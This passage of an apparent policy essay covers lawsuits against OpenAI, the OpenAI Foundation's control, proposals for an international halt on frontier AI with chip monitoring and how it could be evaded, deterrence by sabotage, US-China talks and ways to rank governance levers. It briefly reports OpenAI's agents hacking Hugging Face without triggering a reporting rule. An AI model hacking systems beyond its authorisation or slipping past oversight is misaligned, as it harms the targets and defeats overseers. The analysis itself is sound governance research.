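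The states are following the approach New Mexico took against Meta, as Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains. New Mexico argued that Meta had called its platforms safe for children when it knew they weren't, and won $942 million in penalties and other relief. This approach avoids some difficult questions about whether a chatbot is a defective product, because the case depends mainly on whether the company told the truth. OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

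OpenAI could easily afford one such defeat. It filed confidential papers in June for a share listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Nine awards of $942 million, one for each state now suing, would come to less than 1% of that valuation. A larger coalition would be more dangerous, and 42 states have already subpoenaed OpenAI's records. To settle claims by nearly every state, Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children.

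Some of the suits also ask the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would restrict OpenAI's research far more than anything Jennings and Bonta obtained. A court is unlikely to grant it, because researchers have no reliable test of alignment for a judge to apply, and a ban on a type of research is a strange remedy for misleading customers. A settlement over age checks and warnings is much more likely.

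Jennings and Bonta could change who makes OpenAI's safety decisions before anyone was hurt, but only because OpenAI was a charity that needed their cooperation. A consumer suit would also work against Google or xAI, but it usually starts after the harm, and a company can reduce its exposure by making fewer claims about safety.

### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and others of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously, after about two hours, that he had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

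Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. He may struggle, because the deadline for his suit is a question of fact, and the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's view. The restructuring therefore stands for now. But OpenAI's directors testified under oath at the trial, and the attorneys general can use that testimony, which includes Kolter's account of the two delays and Taylor's description of the foundation.

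### When staff pressure works

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and published principles ruling out AI for weapons. The signatories were less than 5% of Google's workforce, whereas more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter to its board in 2023. The Google employees succeeded partly because the contract was reportedly worth only about $15 million at first, when Google's yearly revenue was over $100 billion. Other contractors took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

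Staff had less success during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to insist on Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI announced its classified contract almost immediately. It soon amended the wording on domestic surveillance, but customers and commentators had also complained, so the change can't be credited to staff alone. Refusing the Pentagon also did a company far more harm than it had in 2018, as Anthropic's case showed.

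Staff have the most influence when they are hard to replace, could move together to another employer, and want something their current employer can grant without great loss. Support from investors helps most of all. In 2023 OpenAI's staff and investors wanted the same thing, so the staff's victory is poor evidence that they could stop a profitable release that investors wanted. Employees worried about safety have mostly left one at a time. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led research on controlling very advanced AI, both left in May 2024, and the company carried on. A resignation also removes someone who could have objected to the next decision.

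Former employees arguably achieved more through the attorneys general, who could delay something OpenAI badly wanted. Current staff may lose bargaining power as AI does more of their research, since a threat to leave is weaker if the company can manage without them.

### How much control the foundation really has

The main evidence that these checks constrained OpenAI is its change of plan in 2025. The original proposal would have ended the non-profit's control, and with it most of the attorneys general's oversight. OpenAI dropped that proposal, accepted a committee that can stop a release, and agreed to let the mission override profit on safety.

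Critics think managers and investors kept the control that matters. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter's testimony partly counters this claim. But the restructuring took away the non-profit's rights to govern AGI and to receive all profits above the caps, and the mission no longer comes before profit in decisions such as lobbying.

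OpenAI withheld a model just before signing the White House accord. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* identifies it as GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding it is evidence of caution by OpenAI, but doesn't settle the argument about the foundation's power, because that power matters most when managers want to go ahead with a release.

The committee has one advantage over the board of 2023. Delaying a model for a few weeks is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and staff are unlikely to leave over it. The attorneys general made this modest power harder to take away, which was a real achievement. But the committee would find the power much harder to use just before a share listing, when a delay could cost investors and employees billions of dollars. The foundation would also have a reason to hesitate, because it receives extra shares if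 the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

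## Restraining AI development by international agreement

OpenAI's safety committee can delay OpenAI's models but not those of Google or DeepSeek. To slow or stop development of the most advanced AI everywhere, governments would have to agree on a limit and check that the others kept to it. No governments have done this. The United States and China would both have to take part, and at present neither wants to. A disaster could change their minds, but by then they might no longer have enough control over chips and models to make an agreement work.

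*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an agreement would contain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to adopt one. Barnett also worked on the first paper, so the second is not an independent check of it. Both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders believe that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI uses "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, whereas the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

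### What the agreement would require

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that nearly every other state joins, some for access to AI infrastructure and others under threat of sanctions.

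1. States ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
2. Intelligence and police agencies locate existing AI chips, and the owners move them into monitored data centres. Nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s anywhere else. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Officials track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored data centres receive them.
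4. Inspectors check how data centres use their chips. Companies can go on running existing models.
5. States ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or undermine the monitoring. Work on narrow uses, such as self-driving cars, continues.
6. Members stop chips and chip-making machines from reaching countries outside the agreement. They answer violations with diplomacy, then sanctions, and in the last resort by disrupting the offending project.

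The agreement's upper threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's, and those laws only add duties above their thresholds rather than banning training. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the agreement would allow. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model.

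The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only after researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at it, and that nobody could be confident they were trying to help.

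### How each side would check the other

Chips are the easiest part to verify, for the same reasons their export is easy to control. Governments could compare sales records with power consumption and satellite pictures, and send inspectors at short notice.

Once the chips are in a known building, inspectors have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. At first, inspectors would probably need continuing physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could later do much of the checking, but existing designs are mostly prototypes, and Barnett says the mechanisms would have to withstand attacks by states. If neither side trusted the mechanisms, each could switch off its chips and let the other confirm it, but both would then lose the use of existing models as well.

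The research ban would be much harder to check. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a government would also have to prove it had no secret programme, including at military sites it didn't want foreigners to see.

Arms control provides precedents for both success and failure. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after signing it. Data centres are large and fixed, so monitoring them would be somewhat like monitoring missile sites, but a few dozen people working on better training methods would be about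 as easy to hide as a biological laboratory.

### Why training is easier to restrain than use

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte. The largest cluster the agreement leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size would fit on it.

A company could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still have no way to prove it to a rival state, because developers make many copies during training, on many machines, and save earlier versions as they go. Governments would therefore still have to monitor every cluster able to run the model, including small ones, which would be far more intrusive than watching a few large data centres.

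For this reason Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. His definition covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify into one. A model that automates AI research would qualify, because just running it could uncover better training methods.

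Under that definition, the time to act first may be nearly over. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, partly because of models it expected to build. Barnett would let companies keep running existing models because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. Governments adopting the plan now would have to reconsider that, at least for models such as Mythos that are very good at breaking into software.

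### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint, in four groups, and rates how easily each could be reversed.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips |
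| Training thresholds | Training methods keep improving; new approaches need much less training compute | Developers spread training across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI and supports its development; war or shifts of power make agreement harder | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter violations |

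The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and the four pathways rated reversible can do more lasting damage than that label suggests. By his account, eight of the other 14 pathways can lead directly to someone developing a dangerous model, and a state's refusal of inspections is one of them. A government could refuse inspectors this year and admit them next year, but any model its developers had trained in the meantime would still exist.

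Some of these pathways are already partly open. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places, and companies publish research on training a single model across distant sites. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in fairly few large data centres, as Barnett accepts, but a restraint regime could fail if there were enough untracked chips, even if they were a small share of the total. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes up to 100,000 chips. Smugglers may have taken more than that into China in 2024 alone, although those chips presumably went to many buyers.

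Politics may be moving towards restraining AI. American voters mostly went against the industry in November's local votes on data centres, though Barnett worries that people will come to depend on AI and oppose any restraint.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, since they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. That is sensible, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to say how much time any measure would gain.

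### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. The table applies the two ends of that range to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

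| | Threefold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed after two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Compute needed after four years | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Time until the model falls below the ban (10²⁴) | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| Time until it needs no approval (10²²) | 8.4 years | 2.2 years |

The limit on unmonitored clusters erodes in the same way. Sixteen H100s, working at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a day. They would need two years to reach the banned level, so the limit is reasonable today. But after two years of progress at sixtyfold a year, they could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ model in about three weeks. After four years of progress at threefold a year, the same training would still take them two and a half years.

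A sixtyfold rate can't plausibly last long. If it continued for four years, the same 16 chips could train the model in about eight minutes. But even the slow rate would force governments to keep lowering the thresholds and inspecting smaller clusters, until ordinary consumer computers were powerful enough to matter. Progress can also jump suddenly, which averages obscure. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

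This is why the plan includes a ban on research, which its authors say they dislike. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The training ban might slow progress somewhat by itself, because it would stop the large training runs in which developers test many new methods. Nobody has measured how large that effect would be.

### What it costs to keep the option open

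Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, follow what models can do, and talk to one another. He doesn't ask them to halt AI now. He says these steps would impose "relatively small costs today" and keep restraint possible later.

This argument treats preparation as insurance. Let *q* be the probability that governments will one day want to restrain AI, *s* the amount by which preparing now raises their chance of success, *V* the value of succeeding and *K* the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile if *q* × *s* × *V* is greater than *K*. For anyone who thinks human survival is at stake, *V* is so large that this is true for almost any *K*. The more useful questions are whether *K* is really small and whether *s* is large enough to matter.

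Several of the measures are cheap. The EU and California already make developers report some incidents, Nvidia has some foreign customers install tracking software, and research on monitoring costs little compared with a data centre.

Other measures have bigger drawbacks than Barnett suggests. He proposes limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing from large cloud companies instead. A university or a small country would lose control of its own computers, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google would gain customers with no alternative. Keeping chip production concentrated would leave the world dependent on factories in Taiwan, which an earthquake or a war could close. China is spending heavily to escape that dependence and won't stop just to make a future treaty easier.

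The measures also do little about the five pathways that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse. Tracking what models can do may warn a government that a company is about to train a dangerous one, but it doesn't give the government the power to stop the company. Nothing on his list slows the improvement of training methods. To slow it, governments would have to restrict research now, when they only wanted to keep the option of restraining AI development later. The measures therefore protect the part of that option that depends on hardware, but governments may still lose the rest.

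Tracking chips would still be worth a modest cost because it has other uses. Barnett notes that a government would need largely the same monitoring to slow AI development, or to make developers use particular safety techniques, as it would to stop development. Chip tracking would help much less with rules based on legal liability or on companies' own reports.

### The danger of giving states this much control

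Restraining AI development by international agreement would have far greater downsides than keeping the option open. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would forgo useful AI, companies and financial markets would suffer, inspections could expose secrets, and the United States would give up its lead.

Scher and colleagues also accept that governments could abuse the system. It would put nearly all advanced computing in facilities that states monitor, and let officials track thousands of scientists and question them about their work. They answer that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence and could use it to hold power permanently. They suggest limiting the new powers through narrow legal definitions, international control and transparency.

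Their comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest of their case, because a would-be dictator could use a superintelligence only if it obeyed him, and they don't think anyone is on course to build one that would. The reply is more persuasive to someone who is optimistic about alignment, since that person should worry more about who gives the orders. It also leaves out intermediate options, such as strict licensing of a few developers with independent audits, which would give officials less power than a worldwide halt. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either.

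Other countries would have reason to object too. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and Scher and colleagues want to keep its membership small so that it can change the rules quickly. France or India might see this as two powers preserving their own position. The plan also differs from China's declared policy. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman said in September 2026 that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

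### Why rivals might refuse, or cheat

Suppose a state that has signed the agreement considers a secret project. Let *d* be the probability that others discover it in time to stop it, *G* what the state would gain by succeeding and *L* what it would lose if caught. The state can expect to lose by cheating when *d* × *L* is greater than (1 − *d*) × *G*. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need more than a 90% chance of finding the project in time. They might manage that for a large data centre, but probably not for a small research group. In the game Intelligence Rising, at least one side usually broke such agreements.

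But *G* depends on what leaders believe. A leader who thinks a superintelligence would probably escape its makers' control has little to gain from building one in secret. Leaders' opinion of the danger may therefore matter more than the quality of the inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They think even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to change this. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. But a leader who accepted the 10% figure might still race if he thought his rival would otherwise take the same gamble and win.

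The agreement would also leave existing chips intact, so a state that openly withdrew could start a large training run quite soon, giving the others little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay such a run by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

### Deterrence as an alternative

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offer a competing proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that if a state sees a rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI, it will sabotage the rival's project, first covertly and then, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Because each side knows this, neither should try to race ahead. They call the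 result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Deterrence has the great advantage of needing no treaty, because each state relies on its own spies and weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such deterrence already exists to some extent.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack. A state following this strategy would have to strike before its rival had attacked, relying on secret evidence about how close the rival was. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, couldn't say for certain when the company had crossed its threshold for accelerated research. A foreign intelligence agency would know less, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers. The strategy's proponents suggest reducing this danger by making clear in advance what would provoke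 which response.

Sabotage also depends on many of the same conditions as an agreement. Attackers need to know where the chips are, and training must require large data centres that they can damage. The threat of sabotage would encourage each country to hide its data centres and spread them out, which would make both deterrence and a later treaty harder.

The two proposals can be combined. Barnett lists a lack of credible deterrence as one way to lose the option of restraint, and accepts that states might need military force in extreme cases. Using force to back an agreed limit would be less dangerous than using it without one, because both sides would know which act was forbidden and inspectors could resolve some false alarms. But if leaders won't agree to a limit, the threat of sabotage may be the only option left.

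### Where US-China talks stand

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, though not about limiting its development. They agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that talking would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. The first session took place that September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

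During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two sides formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In almost identical announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they scheduled another exchange for November.

The channel still lacks important details. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said that the November talks should define a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. In mid-November the public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without triggering California's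 reporting rule, and a similar gap in the channel's definitions could let a serious incident go unreported.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Their dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

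Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told an interviewer afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also gave a narrower version, covering only "major" military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about the use of nuclear weapons. Such promises would be very hard to verify, and they restrict one use of AI without limiting what anyone may train.

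The two governments also disagree about regulation. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that at the same summit, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, while Xi and other Asian leaders called for rules. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a halt would give up that lead. That week the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the change as a strain on relations. Chip restrictions help governments learn where chips are, but they also give China a reason to build a supply chain that American inspectors cannot see.

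Even so, the talks resemble the beginning of the plan by Scher and colleagues, who would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add limits as political support grew. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Barnett suggests that the two countries exchange the locations of their major data centres. Neither would have to slow down, and each could check the other's list against its own satellite images.

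## How knowledge of levers sets priorities

Planners in AI strategy work both backward and forward. In backward planning, they start from a goal or a theory of victory and ask what would have to happen first. In forward planning, they start from what particular actors can do and ask which of those things are worth doing. Both methods can lead to the same proposal, such as an exchange of data centre locations between Washington and Beijing. The exchange appeals to forward planners because the two governments might accept it. Backward planners whose goal is a verified halt would also propose it, because inspectors have to know where the chips are.

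### Backward and forward planning

The research group Convergence Analysis argues for planning backwards, and quotes the chess champion José Raúl Capablanca's advice to study the endgame before everything else. Its proposed endgame is "existential security", a state in which AI poses a negligible risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, either permanently or for long enough that people can plan their future carefully. A planner who thinks an international halt is the way to get there can reason that a halt requires verification, which requires knowing where the chips are, which in turn requires tracking them. Members of Congress can contribute to this plan by voting for the Chip Security Act.

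Stein-Perlman suggests planning forwards when an actor has unusual abilities and is likely to try a good idea. Nvidia is such an actor, since it can make customers install tracking software without waiting for a law. Someone who studied Nvidia's options could suggest this requirement without having a treaty in mind.

Backward planning alone tends to produce requirements that nobody will meet. Scher and colleagues' plan for a halt needs the United States and China to lead it, and neither wants a halt. Forward planning alone can produce activity with no clear purpose. The US government found that it could get shares in chip companies, for example, but it is unclear what it wants to achieve with them. Export controls similarly gain months that nobody has to use for safety.

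Stein-Perlman also recommends writing a playbook of plans for different possible futures. This is a lot of work because there are so many of them. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a shortcut in 2022 that he called nearcasting. Planners assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up science and technology, arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. They can then name the actors and levers involved instead of guessing what institutions will exist in 2050. Early planning could also matter most in a world with little time to prepare.

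Karnofsky imagined a company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within about a year and can delay deploying it by 6 to 24 months without a competitor deploying something similar first. He asked what Magma should do with that time. He hoped people would repeat such exercises and learn from how their answers changed. Anyone repeating this one now should probably give Magma less time, since OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks.

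The assumption that the world will look like today's may also be wrong. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* contrasts two paths to AGI. If progress speeds up quietly inside AI companies, AGI arrives before institutions have changed much, and the most urgent task is preparing to use AI for safety research. If AI transforms the economy first, it will be a much bigger political issue by the time anyone can build AGI, and governments may struggle to keep up with industry. There are signs of both in 2026. Anthropic says the acceleration of its research has passed its threshold, and AI was a prominent issue in the midterm elections.

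### A ranking with invented numbers

Suppose a campaign group can afford to advocate one of two levers. Lever A is a federal law that makes developers report serious incidents, which Congress is already likely to pass. Lever B is a law that makes cloud providers check who is renting large numbers of chips, which Congress probably won't pass. The value of advocating a lever is the rise in the chance that someone uses it, multiplied by its effect:

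value = (chance with the campaign − chance without it) × effect

The numbers are invented, and the effects are in arbitrary points. The campaign would raise A's chance from 70% to 75%. A has an effect of 20, so advocating it is worth 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. The campaign would raise B's chance from 5% to 15%. B has an effect of 12, so advocating it is worth 0.10 × 12 = 1.2.

B is the better choice for the campaign, even though A is more likely to pass and does more good. With the campaign's help, A's expected effect is 0.75 × 20 = 15, and B's is only 0.15 × 12 = 1.8. But Congress would probably pass A anyway, so little of A's effect would be due to the campaign.

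The order depends heavily on B's effect. Suppose the 12 points come from two points a year for six years. If customers learn after three years to split their rentals among many providers, the effect is only 6 points. The law could also do harm by driving customers to foreign providers that no American official can inspect. If there is a one-in-three chance that this makes the effect −12 points, the expected effect is (2/3 × 12) − (1/3 × 12) = 4 points.

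| Case | Rise in chance | Effect | Value of advocating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever A | 5 points | 20 | 1.0 |
| Lever B, as first estimated | 10 points | 12 | 1.2 |
| Lever B, evaded after three years | 10 points | 6 | 0.6 |
| Lever B, with a one-in-three chance of backfiring | 10 points | 4 | 0.4 |
| Lever B, if it does more harm than good | 10 points | −5 | −0.5 |

The two levers tie when B's effect is 10, so B becomes the weaker lever if customers start evading the law in less than five years. In the last row, a more persuasive campaign would do more damage.

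If the campaign for B costs twice as much as the campaign for A, A is better value even on the first estimate. Campaigners also often argue that a modest law will lead to a stronger one. If passing A would raise B's chance by ten percentage points, and the campaign raises A's chance by five, this effect adds only 0.05 × 0.10 × 12 = 0.06 to the value of advocating A. The argument is much stronger for a campaign that could decide whether A passes.

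Nobody can measure whether a campaign will raise a law's chances by five points or ten, so a lead as small as B's should count for little. The calculation is more useful for showing which estimate people should argue about. In this case, it is the estimate of how long B would last, which someone who knows the cloud business could help to improve.

### How the choice depends on one's view of AI

People who agree on what a lever does may still disagree about whether it is good. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, consider three dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI, wars caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to gain power over everyone else. Someone worried about a takeover might give worldwide chip tracking an effect of 20, while someone worried about concentrated power might give it a negative effect, because a few governments would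 know who owns the world's computing power.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, group about 400 research questions under four scenarios. In the first, governments build the means to stop dangerous AI projects and eventually halt frontier development. In the second, the US government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. In the third, called light-touch, companies carry on with little regulation. In the fourth, countries slow one another's AI development by threatening sabotage. The table gives Barnett and Scher's risk ratings. Lock-in means harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

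| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher would first fund the "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. They accept that there isn't enough political will for a halt now, so they want governments to keep a later halt possible while they still can.

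The ratings seem to describe a successful halt. A failed attempt could leave the world with secret projects and angrier governments, which would not deserve three "low" ratings. In terms of the formula, the table covers effects but not the chance of achieving them. Barnett and Scher do list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks, but it could outweigh all the others.

By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative, but only as fast as people and organisations can change, which is slower than the technology. If AI designs new drugs quickly, for instance, patients will still wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make the trials faster, whereas many people only point out the delay. They also plan to test whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert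 reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents had written. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up, because METR was surest about tasks that a computer can grade.

Kapoor and colleagues would prioritize resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, give examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material, pay for AI-assisted security tests at hospitals, schools and power grids, and reward people for finding flaws in more than technology companies' products. These measures help whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none. Controls on models depend on a single chokepoint, so one cheap new training method could make them ineffective.

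Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders have already adapted to automated tools that find flaws far faster than people can, but this probably understates the change. In FFmpeg, Mythos Preview found a flaw that such tools had repeatedly missed. Resilience also protects less against loss of control than against misuse. Better security makes a hospital harder to hack, but it may offer little protection against a system much more capable than the hospital's defenders.

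Part of the disagreement comes from using different historical analogies. *Components of Strategic Clarity* treats such analogies as one element of a strategic perspective, along with assumptions, a theory of victory and intermediate goals. Barnett draws on nuclear treaties, while Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security and say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Scarce chips make the nuclear analogy reasonable for training frontier models, but the analogy is much weaker for running them.

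Resilience already has a large funder. The OpenAI Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants, according to its *Resilience in the age of AI*. That is a lot for the field, but only about a thousandth of the value of the foundation's stake in OpenAI after the restructuring. AI companies also have a reason to favour resilience, because better defences at hospitals don't restrict what a company can release.

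### Testing proposals against five conditions

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) asks why AI development keeps accelerating even though leading researchers warn that it could threaten human existence. He looks for five conditions.

1. Several actors decide independently, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each can show restraint or push ahead, and pushing ahead harms the others.
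3. Each does better by pushing ahead, whatever the others do.
4. Every actor would be better off if all showed restraint than if all pushed ahead.
5. Something prevents enforcement, such as the lack of a world government or of reliable monitoring.

Dasdan proves that when the third and fourth conditions hold, a single round of the game has only one stable outcome, in which everyone pushes ahead. He then checks which obstacles remain under each of six common proposals. Voluntary self-regulation doesn't remove the reward for racing. Treaties lack an enforcer, and national laws may send developers abroad. Safety research makes AI less dangerous, but developers still gain from being first. Controls on computing power weaken as training methods improve, and monitoring electricity use can't distinguish AI from other heavy uses.

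Cooperation is easier if the actors expect to keep dealing with one another. Suppose they all show restraint until someone detects cheating, then all race for good. Let *G* be what an actor gains by cheating for one period, *v* its benefit per period from joint restraint compared with a race, and *ψ* the chance that others detect the cheating. Let *δ* be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1. Dasdan shows that the arrangement holds if, for every actor,

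(1 − *δ*) × *G* ≤ *δ* × *ψ* × *v*

If *G* is twice *v* and *δ* is 0.8, the others need at least a 50% chance of detecting cheating. If *δ* is only 0.5, even certain detection isn't enough. A leader who expects the first superintelligence to settle everything cares little about later periods, so better inspections alone won't keep him in the agreement.

Dasdan calls his work diagnostic and doesn't say what to fund first. He thinks a practical response would combine a consortium of leading AI powers, hardware tracking, safety research and the sharing of exceptional profits. In his model, hardware tracking looks like the best place to start, because it raises *ψ* and one government can begin it alone. But he expects it to become less useful as training needs less hardware. He assessed the proposals by judgement rather than measurement.

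The third condition is the most open to doubt. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would do the same, but races because it isn't. Dasdan accepts that this question is open. If Katzke and Futerman are right, simple measures to build confidence, such as exchanging data centre locations, could achieve a lot, but if the third condition holds, these measures will achieve little unless governments also make racing less rewarding.

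A donor doesn't have to settle this before giving money. Barnett and Scher list emergency response plans as useful in all four of their scenarios, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build early warning systems. For projects that are useful in fewer scenarios, Stein-Perlman suggests weighting each possible future by how likely it is and how much the work would improve it. He also thinks researchers should collectively spread their efforts, because the tenth team working on a given future adds less than the first. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* applies similar reasoning to uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive, and recommends a portfolio of work.

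### Choosing what is feasible over what is needed

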